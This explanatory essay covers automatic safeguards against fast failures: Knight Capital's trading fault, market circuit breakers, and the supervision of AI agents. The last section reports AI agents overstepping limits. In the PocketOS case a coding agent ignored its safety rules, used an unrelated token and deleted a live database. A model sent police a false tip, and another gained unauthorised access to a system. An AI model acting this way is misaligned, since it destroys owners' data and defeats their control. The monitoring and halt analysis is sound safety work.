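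The SEC does let a firm count waiting orders at a discount, because some trading strategies complete only a small percentage of their orders. If the firm in the example expects a fifth of its orders to go through, it may count the $1 million as $200,000, for a total of $1.7 million. This avoids needless blocking, much as a process engineer avoids spurious trips, but it makes the limit depend on a forecast. If all the orders went through in a sudden market move, the firm's total would be $2.5 million.

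The position of a check matters as well as its timing. Knight checked orders several times before they reached the router, so those checks could not catch a fault inside it. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, such a check would block any child order that took the total above 1,000. Power Peg had failed because it lost the count it relied on, so the check would need to keep its own.

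Knight had one limit on the router's child orders, which capped their prices at 9.5 per cent above or below the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 parent orders. It also would not have stopped repeated orders at ordinary prices.

*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by the SEC's staff, explains that the rule requires an automatic check if any electronic system helps to carry out a trade, even if the people involved took an hour to agree on the price. A broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades in person may check it by hand. The rule does not specify how many seconds would be too few for a person to check an order. A test based on automation is simpler to enforce than a time limit, and it guards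 against a system quickly repeating an order that people took a long time to agree on.

### Pressure to check less

Pre-trade checks take time, and a fast trader may lose a good price while they run. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed people at more than 30 organisations for *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Competition thus gave firms a reason to weaken protection for the trades that people were least able to interrupt.

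Out-of-control programs were also common. Two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money had experienced at least one, as had every exchange interviewed. One firm had two, and a mistake made while fixing the first caused the second.

Practice seems to have improved since then, though unevenly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found adequate pre-trade checks at all ten firms it examined for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). At many of them, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's server. Some firms still had no formal written procedure for installing new trading software, which was where Knight's trouble began. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the American industry's own regulator, lists common failures, including setting limits at unreasonable levels and exempting certain types of order from price checks.

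### Hand-written code and its surroundings

Knight's router was as fixed as any interlock, in the sense that people had written every line, but that did not make it safe. Power Peg had a working stop in 2003, but it depended on a counter that Knight moved in 2005. The code then did no harm for seven years, until Knight changed the meaning of the flag that activated it. A test in 2003 would not have shown how the code would behave after either change.

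Knight's own reviews had a similar gap. Before the market access rule took effect, its compliance staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster drill to set real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders.

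The case is only weak evidence against fixed protection, because the part that failed was the router, which Knight was using as a controller. A fixed limit on the router's output would probably have stopped the router within seconds, whether its programmers had written it by hand or trained it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) treats the two kinds of program alike in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which advises firms to consider retesting after they change a program's written logic or retrain a machine-learning component.

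### Deciding in advance when to disconnect

The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system. They had to judge whether an unexplained position justified cutting off customers, and each minute they spent deciding cost about $10 million.

A firm can work out beforehand how strong the evidence of a fault must be to justify disconnecting the router, and the faster the system trades, the weaker that evidence can be. Suppose disconnecting would cost $1 million in lost business, and five minutes of diagnosis would cost $51 million if the fault were real. Disconnecting first is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is more than 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. If the positions grew a thousand times more slowly, the same five minutes would cost $51,000, and staff should look for the cause first unless they were at least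 95 per cent sure of a fault.

The British crane driver in the nuclear regulator's example follows a rule of this kind: stop the crane whenever the alarm sounds. A trading firm can put part of such a rule into software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times and stay off until a designated person turns it on again. Firms can place similar spending and rate limits on AI agents. The regulation also requires a way to cancel all waiting orders at once and a written policy for using it.

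Alerts to staff must appear within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades by then, and staff would still have had to react. Alerts are therefore useful mainly for problems that grow more slowly than this one did, or that the automatic limits miss.

Limits also need rules about who can override them. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override or evade by splitting an order. The firm's risk and compliance staff must be involved in changing a hard block. ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. It issued this guidance after finding that firms' practices often differed and were "not always robust".

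Unlike an exchange-wide halt, disconnecting one firm lets everyone else keep trading, but it does not make that firm completely safe. The firm still owns whatever it has bought, and prices can move before it sells. The European regulation therefore requires a plan for managing these positions after a shutdown. Knight had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions after 45 minutes. Had it been disconnected after five seconds, it would have had about $12 million, which it could probably have closed in ordinary trading.

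## Stock and futures markets: pauses in trading

Some sudden market falls happen because many programs react to one another, rather than because of a single firm like Knight. Prices then drop faster than people can judge them. For these cases, exchanges use circuit breakers, fixed rules that pause trading in one share or the whole market once prices have moved by a set amount.

### What a pause does

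During most pauses, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. It usually reopens with an auction, in which everyone trades at the single price that lets the most shares change hands.

Suppose someone wants to sell 500 shares at any price. The waiting buyers want 100 shares at $98, 100 at $95, 100 at $80 and 200 at $60. Without a pause, the order runs through all of them in a fraction of a second, the last trade takes place at $60, and the seller receives an average of $78.60 a share. During a pause, a slower investor has time to notice the fall and offer to buy 300 shares at $94. The auction then matches all 500 shares at $94.

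A pause therefore lengthens the time available, while most interlocks have to work within the time they have. The pause helps only if there is a slower investor who wants to buy. If nobody thinks the shares are worth $94, it only delays the fall.

Pausing a market also does not make it safe in the way that stopping a machine does. Investors who need cash cannot sell, and related shares or futures may keep trading elsewhere. These problems grow with the length of the pause.

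### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Prices had already been falling that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

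At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours.

The program sold more when trading was heavy, as though heavy trading meant that the market could absorb more. Each minute, it tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts others had traded in the minute before, even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

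High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts and then began to resell them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The whole market was therefore trading roughly 3,900 contracts, or $215 million, a second. The buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had shrunk to about $58 million, or about a quarter of a second of trading at that rate.

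At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused the E-Mini for five seconds, because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a preset range. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The selling program kept running and finished at 2:51, while prices were rising.

Many individual shares went on falling because no comparable rule covered them. The market-wide circuit breaker then required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which never fell by more than about 9.2 per cent. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their own automatic pauses to protect themselves from bad data or large losses. As these firms withdrew, the only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments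 before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The cause of the crash remains disputed. CME objected that the large sale made up only about 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini trading. Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, their programs were trading as usual, and checking each one against its specification would not have revealed the danger.

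### Who can use five seconds?

At the rate just before the pause, another five seconds of trading would have involved about 20,000 contracts worth $1.1 billion. But few people could have learned what was happening, decided that the price was too low and placed an order in five seconds. The European rules for trading firms allow an alert to take up to five seconds to reach staff, so a supervisor might hear of such a fall only as the pause ended.

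The pause mostly gave other programs time to respond. Their owners had written them to wait for fresh prices, recalculate the risk, and resume trading if conditions looked normal. Five seconds is plenty of time for a program to do this. The official report mentions algorithms resetting their parameters as one benefit of a pause. Human buyers could join over the following minutes, once the price had stopped falling.

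The recovery is some evidence that the pause worked, and the shares without a pause are a useful comparison. But a rule that acts only after an extreme fall will often precede a rebound even if it has no effect. Many of the shares' usual buyers had also left, so the shares differed from the E-Mini in more than the lack of a pause.

### The American rules since the crash

US exchanges now have two main kinds of circuit breaker. One, "limit up-limit down", which they began to introduce in 2013, covers individual shares. It forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the past five minutes. The band extends 5 per cent either way for most large companies and 10 per cent for most smaller ones. It is wider for very cheap shares, and for many shares near the close of trading.

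Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40, so the band runs from $38 to $42. If the lowest asking price drops to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. Buyers can end it by buying all the shares offered at that price. If they do not, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Programs therefore have 15 seconds to correct the price, and people have time to act only if the programs fail.

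The band moves with the average, so the rule responds to the speed of a fall more than to its size. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute stays only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average and may never touch the band, even though it would lose about 45 per cent in an hour. A market-wide rule covers slower falls by measuring the S&P 500 against the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
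|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the index fell 6 per cent without triggering one.

Longer trading hours may test these rules. In December 2025 the Nasdaq exchange applied to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, but regulators designed the bands and the market-wide halts around the session from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Fewer people are awake at night to respond during a pause, so a five-minute pause might bring back few buyers.

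### When one pause obstructs another

On 24 August 2015, after stock markets had fallen sharply in Asia and Europe, many American shares opened late or at very low prices. The price bands triggered 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each, according to the SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, for example by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling the shares it contains. That morning many of those shares were paused or had not opened, so traders could neither value a fund reliably nor protect themselves by selling the shares. One fund, which held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, fell by more than 40 per cent,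 far more than the shares it held.

The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40 a share, but it has reopened at $28 with a 10 per cent band. Its price can rise only to $30.80 before another pause. If it reopens at the upper limit each time, it must pause at $30.80, $33.88 and $37.27 before it can reach $40. Those pauses delay its return to the correct price by 15 minutes.

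Each pause followed its rule, but the designers had wrongly treated the shares as independent of one another. Exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen. If the auction price would fall outside a set range, the exchange waits another five minutes and widens the range.

### March 2020

The market-wide rule had an easier test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days as the coronavirus spread.

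| Date | Time of halt | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Trading did not halt a second time on any of the four days. A working group of exchanges and other firms reviewed the episode in 2021, concluded that the rule had worked as intended and recommended keeping the thresholds.

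The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened. Nobody could have reacted to one second of trading, but investors had been reading the news and watching futures prices all night. The 15-minute halt gave them time to act on judgements many had already formed. The halts did not reverse the falls, and they should not have if investors had good reason to think companies were worth less.

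### China in January 2016

China's rule lasted four trading days. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. Individual share prices were already limited to moves of 10 per cent a day.

The rule took effect on Monday 4 January. Weak manufacturing figures had come out, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. The index was down 5 per cent shortly after 1:10 p.m., and trading stopped. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed.

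On Thursday 7 January, after China's central bank set a lower value for the currency, the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. The fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming, which ended trading for the day before 10 a.m. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that it had done more harm than good and had drawn the market towards its thresholds.

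The two thresholds were very close together, a weakness that an American rule had once shared. Until 1998 the American thresholds were set in points on the Dow Jones index, so they shrank in percentage terms as the index rose. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall halted trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index took 24 minutes to reach the 550-point threshold that closed the market.

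| Rule | First halt | Closure for the day | Further fall from halt to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% |
| United States, since 2013 | 7% | 20% | 14.0% |

After China's first halt, investors who hesitated could reasonably expect to lose the chance to sell that day. American investors in March 2020 faced at worst another 15-minute halt unless the market fell much further. China's market was also more volatile, so an ordinary bad day could push it past both thresholds.

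### The magnet effect

The tendency the Chinese regulator described is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so cause it. Suppose a shareholder expects to gain 1 per cent by waiting if the market stays open, but would lose 4 per cent if a closure delayed the sale until the next day. Waiting pays only if the chance of a closure is below 20 per cent. As the index nears the threshold, the chance rises above 20 per cent and the shareholder sells. The sale lowers the index further and gives others the same reason to sell.

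Publishing a fixed limit can change how often the market reaches it, because traders know the limit and can act on it. Physical interlocks rarely have this problem. For example, an interlock set to trip at 100 °C does not make the resin in a tank heat up faster.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed theoretically that traders may place their orders earlier when they fear a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, models investors who have borrowed to buy shares. These investors cannot adjust their holdings during a closure, so they sell beforehand to reduce their risk. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to reach it.

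The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied detailed data from Taiwan, where each share had a daily price limit. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. If traders were acting on fear of being unable to sell, the effect should be strong at the lower limit, so some of the acceleration towards the upper limit may have come from enthusiasm for rising shares.

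David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007). When a Spanish share hit its limit, there was a short auction and then trading continued. The 2021 working group did not find a significant magnet effect before the American halts of March 2020 either.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on what traders lose when the limit is reached. Traders have little reason to rush if trading will only pause for a five-minute auction, but a strong reason if the market will close for the day. China's experience fits this explanation, but it covers only two days, both with bad economic news. A market that is already falling fast is also more likely to reach any threshold, whether or not traders are thinking about it. Prices did not settle after the rule ended either, and the Shanghai Composite index fell 6.4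 per cent on 26 January.

Pauses can have drawbacks even without a magnet effect. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examined pauses in the trading of individual shares on Nasdaq. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a better price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. A pause may therefore be useful for preventing absurd prices but a poor way to calm a market.

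### AI agents as traders

The programs of 2010 mostly followed strategies that people had chosen, whereas AI agents could also devise strategies themselves. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also doubted that human approval could solve the problem, saying that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action an agent takes (Breeden, 2026).

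Breeden raised, as a question for research, whether safeguards resembling circuit breakers or kill switches could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank is studying such risks in simulated markets with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They aim to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders buy or sell together. Another idea is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Like the penalties in the racing drones' training, this would encourage good behaviour without guaranteeing it.

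Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how AI models could affect financial stability in the 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* and returned to AI in "Principals and Agents" (11 November 2026; Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

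Circuit breakers protect against only some of these dangers. Agents that learned to keep prices slightly unfair to everyone else might never move them far enough to trigger a pause. A pause also cannot make anyone return to the market. In 2010 it probably helped that the traders who came back had different aims and programs. If most agents used the same model and received the same news, they could spend a pause recalculating and then place the same orders as before.

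Trading firms have not yet gone far in this direction. Breeden said they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, citing a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By 2026 the Bank expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", according to its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

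Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set limits, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so they do not show how many agents trade. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but it warns that agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent works as intended.

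Longer pauses would give people more time, but only people who still understood the market could use it. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that people would still understand it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, his paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, argues that agents may learn how people think while people remain unable to anticipate the agents. It calls for dividing markets into segments in a way that preserves a human fallback. This might keep some human traders practised, though it could also leave fewer buyers in each segment.

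Unlike a pause for everyone, a kill switch for AI agents alone, used while the market was open, would let other traders keep selling. If the agents had become the main buyers, few buyers would remain for those sell orders. Something similar happened to individual shares on 6 May 2010, when automated firms withdrew one by one and some prices fell to a cent. Regulators would therefore probably need to pause the whole market before disconnecting the agents, and confirm that enough other buyers were ready before reopening it.

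## Software agents: acting faster than people can review

An AI agent that does office work can send commands nearly as fast as a trading program, and its commands are more varied. Within a minute it might delete a folder, e-mail a customer and issue a refund. Any of these could be a mistake, depending on what the agent's owner wanted, and that is harder to check than whether a trading order exceeds a dollar limit.

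### One agent, five steps

Suppose an online shop gives an agent access to its files, customer database and payment account. The owner asks it to merge duplicate customer records and refund anyone whom the shop charged twice. Each action goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as merging two records or refunding $40.
2. A person or a program approves the command or blocks it.
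3. The database or the payment company executes it.
4. The shop's software logs it.
5. Someone reviews the log and tries to reverse any mistakes.

People fall behind software agents both when approving commands before they run and when reviewing them afterward. If an agent proposes two commands a second, it proposes 7,200 in an hour. At 15 seconds per command, one person would need 30 hours to check them, so keeping up would take 30 people. A company with only one reviewer can make the agent wait for approval, which cuts its speed to a thirtieth. Otherwise, the reviewer can approve commands unread or check the log after they have run. A single agent usually works more slowly than this, but a company may run several at once.

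Reading a random sample of the log can reveal frequent mistakes. If the agent gets one merge in 100 wrong, a reviewer who spends an hour and a half reading 360 randomly chosen commands has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. But if a single command deletes the customer table, the same sample has a 5 per cent chance of including it, and the reviewer would see it only after the table had been deleted.

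### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 999 requests in 1,000 were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

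Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and dangerous, which blocked 89 per cent of them. The breakdown below is calculated from the published totals.

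| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. The two tended to miss the same commands, so a process engineer would not treat them as fully independent layers.

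The testers also grew less alert, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. None of their own data was at stake, so people guarding a real database might do better. Figures from real use also count against manual approval, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

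Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything.

How long agents run unattended varies widely. The median turn, meaning the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop, lasted 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. At two commands a second, an agent would send 90 commands in the median turn and 5,400 in 45 minutes.

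Experienced users in that study approved everything automatically in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5. They seem to have switched from checking each command to watching the work and stepping in. Part of the change may reflect users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text. Watching works when damage builds up gradually, but if a single command does all of it, the user steps in too late.

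### PocketOS: nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that did not match.
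2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. To do so it used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it also allowed the deletion of live data.
4. It sent one delete command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.

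The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion erased them too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, according to its own Mahmoud Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

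PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent cited an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterward. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a similar caution from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who said that a model's reasoning does not always show its motives accurately. But the deletion itself shows that the instruction did not control what the agent did. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and wants enforcement built into the systems that agents use.

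An approval request might not have saved the database either. A reviewer as attentive as Anthropic's testers would have stopped the deletion about one time in seven.

Railway already had a better safeguard, but only on its website, where customers who deleted a volume had 48 hours to change their minds. Programs that sent the same command directly had no such period, because Railway had built that route for scripts that expected immediate results. The safeguard therefore didn't cover the faster users. Railway soon extended the 48 hours to every deletion, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives as one reason that agents move faster than people.

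### Stopping takes seconds, noticing can take months

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of any of the company's research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. This doesn't include the time needed to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI included a halt of this kind among the safeguards it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

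On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

The table applies the formula for exposure before stopping to several delays, assuming an agent takes two actions a second. The second row adds Control Room's 35 seconds to two 30-minute limits from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The third row uses the delay from the OpenAI incident, in which a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it.

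| Delay | Length | Actions at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|
| From the decision to the halt | 35 seconds | 70 |
| OpenAI's limits for alerting and pausing, plus the halt | 1 hour 35 seconds | 7,270 |
| OpenAI's earlier incident | 2 hours 48 minutes | about 20,000 |
| False tip, until Anthropic found it | 72 days | 12.4 million |
| False tip, until the police knew | 81 days | 14.0 million |

The last two figures are hypothetical, since the tip was a single action. It also did little harm, because the police system marked it as spam and a person vets every tip before detectives follow it up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among incidents with "minimal real-world impact". But an agent that kept making such a mistake for 72 days would do nearly all its damage before anyone noticed. Cutting the time needed to halt it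 from 35 seconds to one would prevent 68 actions, while finding the fault after one day instead of 72 would prevent more than 12 million.

OpenAI's two time limits cover noticing a problem and deciding whether to stop. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the responsible teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so stopping is the default when people are unsure. Together the two limits account for 99 per cent of the delay in the table's second row, so carrying out the halt faster would hardly shorten it.

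An incident can be logged and still go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic found the incident only in August, because an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At a minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts and 4,000 to read them all, so at this scale people can review only what software selects for them.

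### Six remedies compared

| Remedy | What it stops | What it costs | Effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Actions outside the agent's task, however fast | Setting up access for each new task | A token limited to web domains could not have deleted the volume |
| Spending and rate caps | Long runs of harmful actions | Interruptions on busy days | None, because one command did the damage |
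| Delays on irreversible actions | Mistakes that someone notices before the delay ends | Storage, and waiting when a deletion is urgent | Crane noticed within 10 minutes and would have had 48 hours |
| Backups and rollback | Permanent loss of data | Storage, and any work since the last backup | A daily backup kept elsewhere would have limited the loss to a day |
| Automatic halts | Further actions after a warning sign | Lost or half-finished work after a false alarm | None, unless the warning came before the command |
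| Learned monitors | Some harms that depend on context | Computing, missed dangers and needless blocks | Possibly a block before the command ran |

In the shop, wrong refunds of $40 at two a second would cost $4,800 a minute. A cap of $200 a day would stop the agent after five refunds, or two and a half seconds. Like a trading firm's check before an order leaves, the cap can be enforced without judging whether a particular refund is right. It would therefore let five wrong refunds through each day and would also block a sixth legitimate one.

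A delay gives people more time, as a trading pause does, but they still have to detect the mistake and undo it before the delay ends. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closed for the weekend would have discovered the loss. Nor would a 48-hour delay help with a mistake that takes 72 days to find. A delay can also do harm when speed matters, such as when someone needs to delete a password they published by accident.

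Backups protect data only if a command that damages the data cannot also damage the backups. Railway's backups failed along with the database. Restoring data also cannot recall a sent e-mail or make a disclosed secret private again.

Automatic halts work best when the condition is simple to measure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is close to a fixed interlock because the condition has only two states. Such a halt would suit the incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses, three of which happened because a misconfigured test environment had internet access. OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself breaks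 down, so a breakdown causes a spurious trip instead of leaving models running with no way to stop them.

### When harm depends on context

The resin plant's interlock compares one temperature with one limit, but no single measurement shows whether deleting a file is harmful. The same command might remove a scratch copy or the only record of a customer's order, and the owner may or may not have wanted it deleted.

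Anthropic's account of auto mode gives an example from its own staff in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A rule against deleting branches would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked users who wanted those branches deleted.

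Auto mode uses fixed rules where context matters little and a learned classifier elsewhere. The fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project, which users can reverse. Most other commands go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags a command, the same model checks it again with longer reasoning. People wrote more than 20 default rules for what to block, but the classifier decides whether a command falls under them. Even the ban on sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier is designed never to waive, depends on the classifier to identify what is secret and who is an outsider.

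Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The measured error rates would give these results:

| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | about 7 | 17 |

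The second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through 10 more dangerous actions. Process engineers face the same trade-off with spurious trips. The figure of 17 is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true number could plausibly be between 9 and 30.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat permission for one action as permission for a similar one. Better detection of dangerous commands would not correct this kind of error, because it comes from misreading what the user wants. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

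Context also includes what the agent has already done. An agent can safely delete an old backup while the database exists, or rebuild the database while the backup exists, but doing both could destroy the data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that steps that each looked acceptable could add up to a result nobody would have approved. After pausing internal use of a model that worked unattended for long periods, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

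### Objections to learned protection

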